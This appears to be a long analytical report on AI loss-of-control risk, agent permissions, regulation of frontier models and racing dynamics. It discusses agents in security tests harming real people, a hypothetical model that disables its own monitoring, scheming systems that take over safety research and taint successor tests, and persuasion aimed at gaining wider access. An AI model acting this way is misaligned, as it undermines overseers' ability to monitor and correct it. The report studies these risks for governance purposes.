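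Agents often have more access than they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, in which 6 of the agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30 percent of the time. Even specialists in AI safety can grant too much access. When Britain's AI Security Institute tested agents' hacking ability, it gave them internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have. In a few runs, the agents took action against real people, and the institute paused its riskiest tests. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes it made before resuming most of its testing, including tighter control of internet access and real-time monitoring.

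Checking permissions one by one can also miss risks. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) points out that an agent with no access to sensitive data may still have authority to approve someone else's access. Agents can also pass work to each other. If one agent may read customer records and write to a shared folder, and another may email anything in that folder, together they can send the records to anybody. Each permission looks reasonable on its own, so an operator has to examine all the agents' permissions together.

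### Does broad access eventually lead to loss of control?

Stix and colleagues don't expect such limits to last. They predict that AI systems will become more capable and that operators will give them more access because they benefit from doing so. At some point society would enter what they call a *state of vulnerability*, in which a system has enough capability and access to cause loss of control, or could get them without further human help, and only a trigger is missing. People might bring about this state by choice, or a system might do so by getting round its restrictions.

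The trigger could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction. Users of some early OpenAI models found that the meaningless string "SolidGoldMagikarp" produced bizarre answers. When asked what it referred to, one model explained the word "distribute". Nobody had foreseen this, and Stix and colleagues doubt that anyone could prove in advance that a system has no such faults, so some risk would remain even if researchers solved alignment. A system would also need to be reassessed whenever its capabilities or access changed. They therefore conclude that "every deployment is a roll of the dice". They think most paths from a state of vulnerability end in loss of control, unless safeguards prevent it indefinitely.

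One weakness of Stix and colleagues' argument is that a malfunction has to be of a particular kind to cause a disaster. A model that misreads a nonsense word has malfunctioned, but only an extraordinary chain of events would turn that error into one that defeats every attempt to shut the model down. They show that nobody can rule out a disastrous fault, but not that one will occur.

They also give no probabilities, and the word "eventually" depends on them. If the risk is a constant 1 percent a year, the chance of at least one loss of control in a century is

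1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

or 63 percent, and over a long enough time it approaches certainty. If the risk starts at 1 percent and halves every year, the total can never exceed

0.01 + 0.005 + 0.0025 + … = 0.02

or 2 percent, however long people wait. The table gives some other cases, all with invented rates.

| Yearly risk, starting at 1 percent | Total over 100 years | Total over unlimited time |
|---|---|---|
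| Stays the same | 63% | 100% |
| Falls by a fiftieth of its value each year | 35% | 39% |
| Falls by a tenth of its value each year | 10% | 10% |
| Halves each year | 2% | 2% |
| Halves each year, but returns to 1 percent every five years | 32% | 100% |

The conclusion depends on whether the yearly risk falls fast enough. It might, if operators find and repair faults while researchers get better at alignment. The bottom row is closest to what Stix and colleagues describe, because it includes a new system every five years, each with new faults. Each system becomes safe quite quickly, but the total risk over a century is sixteen times what it would be without the replacements. The yearly risk could also rise if access widened faster than safety improved. If it grew by a tenth each year, the total would reach 44 percent in twenty years, compared with 18 percent at a constant rate.

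Even if a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually, that may matter little in practice. If the risk is 1 percent in the first year, half a percent in the second, a third of a percent in the third and so on, the cumulative probability approaches 100 percent, but takes about 10³⁰ years to reach 50 percent.

### Why adopt a dangerous technology slowly?

Limits on AI don't have to be permanent. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) asked how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that might cause a disaster. In their model, each sector uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. If a disaster happens, every sector using the new technology suffers damage in proportion to how good the technology has become, and some of those sectors cannot switch back. They give the example of schools, which may be unable to get rid of chatbots even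 after it becomes clear that they harm learning.

Nobody knows at the start whether the disaster will come, but each quiet year makes it less likely. In their numerical example the initial probability is 20 percent, and a disaster that is going to happen takes 20 years to arrive on average. After t years without one, the probability that it is still to come is

μ = 0.2 exp(−0.05t) / [0.8 + 0.2 exp(−0.05t)]

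which is 8.4 percent after 20 years and 3.3 percent after 40. The risk in any one year is 0.05μ. It starts at 1 percent, like the rates in the table, but falls to 0.42 percent after 20 years and 0.16 percent after 40. Total risk over unlimited time is 20 percent, because that was the chance that there was a disaster to come at all.

Waiting is valuable because a sector that is stuck with the technology can't act on bad news. A sector should adopt once

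αQₙ − Qₒ > μλη × [Qₒ/(ρ − gₒ) + (δ − α)Qₙ/(ρ − gₙ)]

Qₙ and Qₒ are the quality of the new and old technologies, gₙ and gₒ are their growth rates, α is how well the new one suits the sector, and δ is the damage it would do there. The left side is the extra output from switching now. On the right, μλ is the current yearly risk (λ is 0.05 in the example), η is the chance of being unable to switch back, and the bracket is the value of everything the sector would then lose, with future years discounted at the rate ρ. The extra output grows as the new technology improves relative to the old one, while μ shrinks, so every sector eventually adopts the new technology unless the disaster happens first. The sectors where the new technology would do the least damage adopt it earliest.

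Acemoglu and Lensman assume that damage would be one to five times a sector's output and that half the sectors using the new technology could not switch back to the old one. The old technology grows at 2 percent a year. If the new one grows at 2.6 percent, then under their formula no sector adopts it for about 18 years, 29 percent of sectors have adopted it by year 30, and 78 percent have by year 40. If it grows at 3.8 percent, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Faster growth slows adoption because the potential damage grows with the technology, and when future gains are that large, delaying them loses little compared with ruining them. This holds only where the damage would exceed the technology's output. Where the damage would be smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

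The exact dates shouldn't be taken seriously, because they depend heavily on the assumption that society learns about the danger equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. That assumption makes waiting very informative. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use might teach people something, in which case it would make sense to experiment in a few sectors. They also measure damage in the same units as output, which suits lost production much better than extinction.

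This model is mainly about misuse, and misaligned AI adds a further difficulty. A system might behave well only while it has little power, so twenty years of good behaviour in call centres would be very weak evidence of how it would behave if it controlled a power grid. Gradual adoption still limits the damage such a system could do, but the growing confidence that justifies each expansion might be mistaken.

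### When should the rules differ by sector?

Left alone, firms in the model adopt too early because they count only the damage they would suffer. They may also adopt in the wrong order. AI-generated disinformation might be a disaster for democracy and still be profitable for a social media company, so one of the most dangerous sectors could be among the first to adopt. A government could correct this with a separate tax for each sector, equal to the expected damage that firms there ignore. A single tax rate for all sectors could slow adoption but couldn't change the order.

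In that case Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a *regulatory sandbox*. Sectors where the technology could do little harm may use it freely, and the others may not use it until the risk has fallen far enough. They prove that some rule of this kind is better than leaving firms alone if firms bear less than the full damage and sectors differ only in how much damage they could do and suffer. A particular ban could still be a bad idea. The regulator has to know roughly which sectors are the most dangerous, and keeping AI out of hospitals for decades because of a small risk could easily do more harm than good.

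The case for restricting AI in a sector is strongest when failure there would do great damage, mostly to people outside the organization using the AI, and would be hard to reverse. Control of the electricity grid probably meets these conditions. Some laws already impose limits of this kind.

The restricted uses should include AI research, even when no customer uses the model. A laboratory that uses its own model to build the next one is a tiny part of the economy, but a hidden fault in that model could pass into every system that other sectors later adopt.

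### Why limits tend to loosen

An agent that has to ask before every step is safe mainly because it does very little. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* observes that agents are valuable because they are flexible, so developers are tempted to give them broad access from the start. It recommends judging any permission system by how often it blocks legitimate work and how much it burdens users, as well as by how many attacks it stops. This is sensible because people will switch off a safeguard they find too annoying.

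Competition makes it more tempting to loosen restrictions on AI. Bengio and colleagues note that those who deploy AI may expect a lasting advantage from adopting it early. If one electricity company lets its AI agent operate the equipment and halves its staff, its rivals will find it expensive to keep their own agents on read-only access. Armies face stronger pressure, because a commander who insists on approving every action an AI takes may lose to one who doesn't.

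Stix and colleagues also worry that much more advanced systems could persuade people to give them more access, or get round the limits altogether. They could do so without lying. After a power cut, the agent at the electricity company might truthfully report that it foresaw the fault and could have prevented it if allowed to switch one circuit. Refusing would then look foolish, and the same argument would work again after the next power cut. In the email example, Stix and colleagues think the risk of manipulation is probably low if the assistant has no way to ask for more permissions. But some users would find such requests helpful, so the paper advises weighing the benefit against the risk in each case. A company that allows requests could require approval from someone who doesn't benefit from the extra output.

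Operators who give an AI wider access usually plan to compensate by monitoring it more closely. Monitoring may compensate less well in future, because the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that several properties that make frontier models possible to monitor are weakening.

### Many small uses

Even perfect limits on each system would not prevent some harms. Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell imagine an email assistant that gradually makes its users more anxious about writing to each other and quicker to take offence. The pattern takes years to become obvious to everyone. Stix and colleagues estimate that if this gave an additional 1% of US adults an anxiety disorder, the medical costs would be about $6.3 billion a year. Each assistant only reads and drafts email, so it would easily pass Stix and colleagues' own checklist.

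A much larger version of this worry is *gradual disempowerment*, in which people come to depend on AI for so many things that they lose control of their society without any AI system seizing it. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies methods from safety engineering to AI and stresses that a larger system could become dangerous even if every AI in it works exactly as its developers trained it to.

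Suppose a tax office uses one AI to sort returns, another to choose whom to audit and a third to draft decisions on appeals. Each can access only the files it needs, and an official signs every decision. After fifteen years, the people who knew how to do the work themselves have retired, and the officials sign because they have no basis for disagreeing. If the same thing happened in courts, banks and ministries, people might no longer be able to change how these institutions run, even though no system had been given excessive permissions or exceeded its limits.

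Least privilege doesn't help here, because it limits an AI's access to what a task requires but doesn't address whether a person should still be doing the task. Sector rules might do more, since they can keep some decisions in human hands however well AI performs. The tax office could also have its staff decide a random tenth of appeals without the AI's help, which would preserve their skill and show how often they disagree with it. The office would have to pay for this every year, even when nothing seemed wrong.

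## Which rules can stop a dangerous deployment today?

Suppose an AI company discovers, a week before a launch, that its new model sometimes switches off the monitoring software on the machine it runs on. Nobody at the company can explain this, but the managers decide to go ahead because a rival is about to release something similar. In the European Union, regulators could make the company take the model off the market. In the United States, no AI safety law gives officials that power, although the federal government has held back some releases by other means. If the company instead used the model only internally, to build the next one, regulators in either place might never hear about the problem.

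| Rule and status | What it requires | Who decides if a model is safe enough | Internal use | On a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice, enforceable since August 2026 | Assess and reduce systemic risks from the most advanced models | The developer, but the European Commission can overrule it | Disputed | Fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
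| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | The developer | Confidential summary to the state every quarter | Fine of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Much the same, plus registration with the state | The developer | As in California | Fine of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
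| White House Accord, signed September 2026 | Monitor and audit models in training and deployment | The developer, under its board's oversight | No separate rule, but training is included | No legal penalty |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill, not yet law | Outside evaluation of models for catastrophic risk | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks | Some provisions on automated AI research | The court can block the model |

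### Europe's power to recall a model

Part of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, restricts AI sector by sector. Its list of high-risk uses includes safety components in electricity supply. But the EU has postponed the rules for some high-risk systems until December 2027, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Regulators can already enforce the part of the Act that covers general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots.

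The strictest duties apply to models with *systemic risk*, which roughly means the most capable ones. Their developers must notify the Commission when they know they are building such a model, and must assess and reduce several kinds of risk, including loss of human control. Most of these developers have signed a Code of Practice that sets out how to do this. Under the code, each company writes a safety and security framework, files a detailed report on every model it puts on the market, and reports serious incidents at any stage of a model's life. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that the code lets companies define their own risk tiers and decide how much risk is acceptable.

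The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these duties, prefers to talk to the company first. If that fails, it can demand information, get access to the model for testing and require measures to reduce risk, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. In the most serious cases, the Commission can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

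The legal basis for this is Article 93 of the EU AI Act, which lets the European Commission "request" action from a company. A company that ignores the request risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm WSGR. For a company with $40 billion in annual revenue, the maximum would be $1.2 billion. The Commission can request measures against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", but a withdrawal or recall only has to be necessary and appropriate. In practice the Commission would probably want the same evidence for a withdrawal or recall, because the company could go to court.

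So the Commission could stop the launch in the example, at least in Europe, if it found out in time, which is far from certain. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about the Hugging Face incident from a company's blog post. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August and has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). In the example, an engineer who used that channel might achieve more than any formal request.

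In September, after further trouble with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman told reporters that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Commission had not previously raised that possibility in connection with specific incidents. It is too early to say how much difference the power makes. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed or prevented any release, but its data ended before enforcement began.

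### California and New York hold companies to their own promises

SB 53 and the RAISE Act let the developer decide whether to release a new frontier model, and neither law gives officials the power to block the release. They do require large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report before releasing the model.

If the company in the example were Californian and its own framework ruled out releasing a model that tampers with monitoring, the launch would break the law. The attorney general could then seek up to $1 million per violation, according to AgentScout's *AI Governance Gap Widens*. A company with $40 billion in annual revenue takes in that much every 13 minutes. If the framework didn't mention tampering, the launch might be legal. The company could also weaken its framework before the launch, as long as it published the new version within 30 days.

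These laws make it harder for developers to quietly abandon a promise. But as *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues, they don't guarantee that a framework is any good to begin with. The reporting duties may prove more useful. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or within 24 hours in either state if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. California protects whistleblowers, which New York's law does not, but New York requires developers to register, so its officials know which developers to ask.

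California's SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found no such requirement in any of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York. Strict bills have generally failed, and the ones that passed resemble what the industry already does. Illinois went somewhat further by making outside evaluation mandatory, a requirement that California and New York considered but dropped.

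### Four layers of control, and no penalty

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of controls and audits. A company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure they don't hack into other people's systems. An internal team and an independent external auditor should each check that this monitoring works. All of them should report to an independent committee of the board, which makes sure the problems they find get fixed.

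Banks organise their risk controls in much the same way. In the example, if the staff who monitor the model played down the tampering, the internal team or the auditor might still report it to directors who hadn't spent a year preparing the launch. The accord also covers training, so a company that followed it would look for problems before a model had any customers.

But the accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The companies are to work out standards at regular meetings, and the text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. For now, a board that knew about the tampering and still approved the launch would face no penalty under the accord.

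### What Congress might pass

In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that laws requiring companies to publish information were no longer enough. He compared AI models with aircraft and proposed that a qualified third party test every model above a certain size for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Under his proposal, the government could then block or reverse a release. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that rivals and critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance.

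The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress a few months later was much milder. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises the conditions for blocking a model under the draft, which Politico published on 16 October. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, involve more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal court to block the model.

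The thresholds in Anthropic's draft resemble those in California's laws. SB 53 uses them to determine which disasters a company has to plan for, and it's reasonable to limit that to very large ones, but Anthropic's draft uses them to determine when the government may step in. The model in the example has not harmed anyone, and nobody knows why it switches off its monitoring, so Commerce would have a hard time showing that a catastrophe was imminent. This problem is worst for misalignment, because a court would have almost no evidence to examine if a model hid its goals well.

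Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. Both bills would require outside evaluators to assess the companies and would override state laws such as SB 53 and RAISE. But under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects them to compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. The court would have to weigh the harm that blocking a model might do to its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm from *not* blocking it. He thinks the draft would probably make it harder to stop a model than it is now, since it would also prevent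 state courts and legislatures from suspending one because of catastrophic risk.

Hashim does say the draft handles company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research better than the FRONTIER Act. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reported that an Anthropic spokesperson defended the draft's "sensible policies". The company later admitted that the passage overriding state laws was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it.

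A serious argument for involving a court is that an official who can stop any model can also punish a company for its politics, which Amodei had asked for protection against. But the court can review the decision after the model is halted. Under ARI's proposal, senior officials could halt a model at once, and the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government had asked a court to extend it. In the example, the launch would stop on the day the officials found out, and the company could argue its case soon afterwards. That seems better for a danger that could become irreversible within days, provided the courts move quickly.

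### Limits that companies set for themselves

The company that built a model still mostly decides whether to hold it back. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading AI companies agreed to publish safety frameworks. A typical framework lists some dangerous capabilities, describes how the company will test for them, and sets out the safeguards the company will put in place before releasing a model with those capabilities.

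Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute described the core of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as a pledge to stop building AI systems if their capabilities outran the company's ability to control them. Anthropic loosened the pledge in February 2026, arguing that stopping would do little good if less careful competitors carried on.

The many-developers formula partly supports that argument, since the total risk falls only a little if one developer stops and the others change nothing. But a pledge can influence other companies, and it gives staff something to appeal to when managers are in a hurry. California also now requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so a promise to stop would have some legal force if a company kept it in its framework. Anthropic's competitors don't seem to have done better. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*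 (2026) ranked Anthropic first overall, partly because its safety framework was comparatively well established.

### What the Mythos restriction achieved

The best-known case of a company holding back a model is Claude Mythos Preview, which could reportedly find thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems on its own. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release it publicly and gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could fix their software before attackers had a comparable tool.

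The research group Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. So the defenders had the new capability to themselves for about two months. That is enough time to fix a lot of urgent flaws, but many organisations take longer to install the fixes.

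According to CSIS, the restriction also prompted the White House to consider, for the first time under Trump, reviewing the most capable models before release. The resulting executive order, issued in June, lets companies give the government early access to their models but doesn't require it. That month, OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) called for a stronger federal role. It proposed a national framework based on the state laws and more support for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the federal government.

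All this mainly concerned misuse. Limiting access to a few trusted customers greatly reduces the risk of criminal use compared with a public release. It does less to reduce the risk that the model itself is misaligned, because these customers were using it on some of the world's most important software. The limit also didn't restrict what Anthropic's own staff could do with the model.

### Blocking models without a safety law

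Three days after Fable 5 came out, the federal government used export controls to block access to Mythos and Fable for people who were not US citizens. OpenAI also restricted a launch at the government's request, according to Autonomous Signal's *The Enforcement Gap* (2026), which calls the restriction abnormal. By August, ARI was describing the administration as "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria".

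If that is accurate, informal pressure has held back more models in the United States than any AI safety law. It is fast, and it would probably work on the company in the example if a federal official got involved. But a developer can't design a model to meet criteria it has never seen, and the public can't tell whether a decision was about safety or something else. The June directive divided users by citizenship, which may have made sense for keeping a hacking tool from foreign rivals, but a misaligned model is no safer when its users are American.

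### When the first user is the laboratory

Suppose the company in the example cancels the launch but doesn't want to waste the model, so it gives it to its own engineers to write code, run experiments and help train a successor. The company has avoided most of the rules about release, but it is now using a model that disables monitoring in work where safety depends almost entirely on monitoring.

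Staff normally get new models before customers do. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it to the public. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that in early 2026 the best internal models were about two months ahead of the best public ones. Kwon and Casper explain why the internal versions may be riskier. Companies often use "helpful-only" models, trained to comply with any request. An internal system may also be able to read the company's code, change experimental software, start training runs and direct other AI systems, none of which a customer's chatbot can do.

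*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) describes how a company's internal use of AI could lead to loss of control. The company automates its research with a *scheming* system, one that secretly pursues misaligned goals, without realising that the system is scheming. The system does good work, so the company gives it more computing power and wider access. It may also take over work from the safety researchers who might have caught it. If it helps to train and test its successor, it could pass on its goals or leave a gap in the tests. An evaluator who examined the successor before release would then rely partly on evidence that the scheming system had produced.

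Experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers internal use, and Pistillo calls it an open question. The Act's duties for general-purpose models begin when a company places a model on the market, which seems to exclude internal use. But Recital 97 treats a model as being on the market once its developer has built it into a system and put that system into service, even for the developer's own use. The same recital exempts purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A company might say that its research assistant fits this exemption, and regulators could answer that a system that builds the company's next product is essential to providing it. Kwon and Casper think most internal systems in operational use would be covered, but they note that detailed reports on a model's abilities are due only when it goes on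 the market. Before that, regulators mainly get a general description of the company's procedures.

California's and New York's laws do mention internal use. Developers have to assess its risks, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and send the state a confidential summary every quarter. They must also review their assessments before they use a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines "extensively". A quarterly summary also goes out of date quickly if the system changes every day. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January, then retrains and connects to new tools throughout February. By March it may be far more capable, but if the company considers each change too small to matter, it doesn't have to disclose anything between summaries. Officials also have no independent way to check the summaries.

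The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from 2025, would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights, and would forbid deployment by developers that don't comply. But it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company, so the ban wouldn't cover a model used only internally. The department would also have to know which company to ask, and it would have no reason to ask about a model that nobody outside the company has seen.

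### Would it be safer to keep the strongest models inside?

For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) interviewed more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They described unreleased models that were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. Some wanted to reserve future frontier models for internal use, others thought the companies should stop training new models altogether, and some insiders believed the problems were fixable.

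OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." It said that its responsibility began in training and included its own use of models, and that it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company. It gave the example of a recent model whose training it had delayed to improve security.

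Anthropic is right about this, at least where misalignment is concerned. Keeping a model internal prevents misuse by customers and limits its use to one company instead of thousands. But unreleased models were responsible for the Hugging Face hack. Secrecy would also cut off reports from users and independent researchers, which often reveal faults. And it would not remove the commercial temptation, since a company could stop selling its best model and still use it to get further ahead. In 2025, Stix and Pistillo's group expected some companies to reduce public access for that reason, without any concern for safety.

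Internal deployment therefore needs limits of its own. *AI Behind Closed Doors* recommends that companies test for scheming before staff start using a system, decide who may use it and for what, and set up a board to oversee those decisions. It also recommends that companies tell selected government agencies what the system can do and prepare emergency plans with them. ARI's proposal would give the government more direct control, because its emergency halt covers development and internal deployment as well as release. Other industries already operate under similar supervision. Inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission work inside nuclear plants, and drug companies must submit their trial plans before they test a new medicine on people.

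It is hard to decide when a rule should begin to apply. Researchers must run a model to learn whether it's dangerous, and requiring approval for every experiment would delay safety research along with everything else. A model may also go from an experiment to a tool that the whole company relies on without anybody announcing a deployment. Tying the rule to the model's permissions would probably work better. A developer could test a new model freely in a sealed environment, but would need a second opinion before the model could change the company's main code, start a training run or touch the software that monitors it. An inspector can check a list of permissions much more easily than decide whether use has become "extensive".

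## Why would firms and states take a risk that all of them want to avoid?

When Anthropic weakened its promise to stop building models it couldn't control, it argued that less careful competitors would carry on anyway. Those competitors can make the same argument about each other. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes both men and asks why coordination is so hard when each firm seems to want it.

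Most answers come from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. An outcome can be terrible for everybody and still be *stable*, meaning that no player could do better by changing only its own choice.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect, even though both would prefer mutual cooperation. In a *stag hunt*, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a rabbit alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag if the other will too; otherwise each prefers the rabbit. Both outcomes are stable, so the hunters only need to trust each other to cooperate.

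Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic but writes here for himself, thinks the common description of the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma may make the situation look harder than it is. In his example, two countries, A and B, could rush to build superintelligence. A's leaders think the chance of extinction is 50 percent if A builds it first and 60 percent if B does. If neither rushes, there is more time for safety work and the risk is 10 percent.

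Suppose A's leaders value extinction at 0, a world run by B at 0.5, a shared world at 1 and a world run by A at 1.5. These values are not Carlsmith's, who doesn't put numbers on the worlds in which humanity survives. Suppose also that if both rush, each is equally likely to be first. The table gives the expected value for A.

| | B holds back | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0.9 × 1 = 0.90 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 |
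| A rushes | 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 | half of 0.75 plus half of 0.20 = 0.475 |

A should rush if B does, and hold back if B does. If B's leaders see things the same way, with each side believing itself the safer one, this is a stag hunt. Against a cautious rival, rushing pays only if

0.5 × (value of winning) > 0.9 × (value of the shared world)

so winning has to be worth more than 1.8 times the shared outcome. Leaders who dread their rival might well think it is. If the shared world is worth exactly halfway between the other two, rushing pays when a world run by B is worth less than a ninth of a world run by A. Leaders who think defeat is no better than extinction are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, even though they accept that rushing multiplies the risk of extinction by five.

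A's best choice also depends on what it expects B to do. With the values in the table, A should hold back only if it is at least 65 percent confident that B will. Carlsmith warns that if both sides keep announcing that the other is bound to defect, their predictions may become self-fulfilling. He also describes a more hopeful possibility, in which two rushed projects are much more dangerous than one. If the risk with both rushing were above 80 percent, A would do better to hold back even if B rushed.

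*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, works out how likely a disaster has to be before the game changes. Suppose nothing happens if nobody builds, a lone builder gains W if its AI is aligned, and everyone loses D if it isn't. If p is the probability of disaster, building alone stops being worthwhile once

p > W / (W + D)

If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10 percent risk of disaster is enough to turn the race into a stag hunt. If disaster is only as bad as winning is good, the risk has to be 50 percent. The threshold doesn't depend on how bad losing is, because this comparison assumes the rival isn't building anything. But the post assumes a pause is perfectly safe and lasting, which is more generous than Carlsmith's 10 percent.

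### The first formal model

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

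A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e measures enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to all of them. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, the race depends mainly on capability, and a team gains little by skimping on safety.

If nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, each team compares the extra chance of winning with the extra danger. With n teams they all settle on

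s = μ / (en)

or on complete safety if that comes to more than 1. With five teams, μ = 2 and e = 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the risk of disaster is 60 percent. The table applies their formulas to some other cases, all with μ = 2.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
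| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, reducing enmity never raises the risk, but adding teams usually does. More teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. At μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

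Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the risk in their model is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. This is because a team that knows a rival is just behind it has a reason to drop precautions. But sharing more information doesn't always increase the risk. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 0.5, the risk is 56 percent if each team knows only its own capability and 42 percent if each knows both.

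This isn't a good argument against letting rivals inspect each other. The teams choose their safety level only once, so they can learn only how close the race is. They can't see a rival slow down and then slow down too.

### Racing, pacing and the speed of safety work

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can take a risk both want to avoid. The paper appeared in September 2026, the same month Amodei called for *pacing the frontier*, or slowing AI development so that safety work can keep up.

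Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any time. Its capability is the sum of its past progress. The safety threshold is the level of capability that alignment research and institutions can currently cope with, and it rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger as long as the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. If that firm goes above it, both firms face the same hazard rate, which may increase the further the firm is above the threshold. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good.

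If A₁ is a firm's own capability and A₂ its rival's, the firm earns

profit = exp(a·A₁ − b·A₂)

so a is how quickly its own progress raises its profit, and b is how quickly its rival's progress lowers it. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a is larger than b, so the firms both gain if they advance together.

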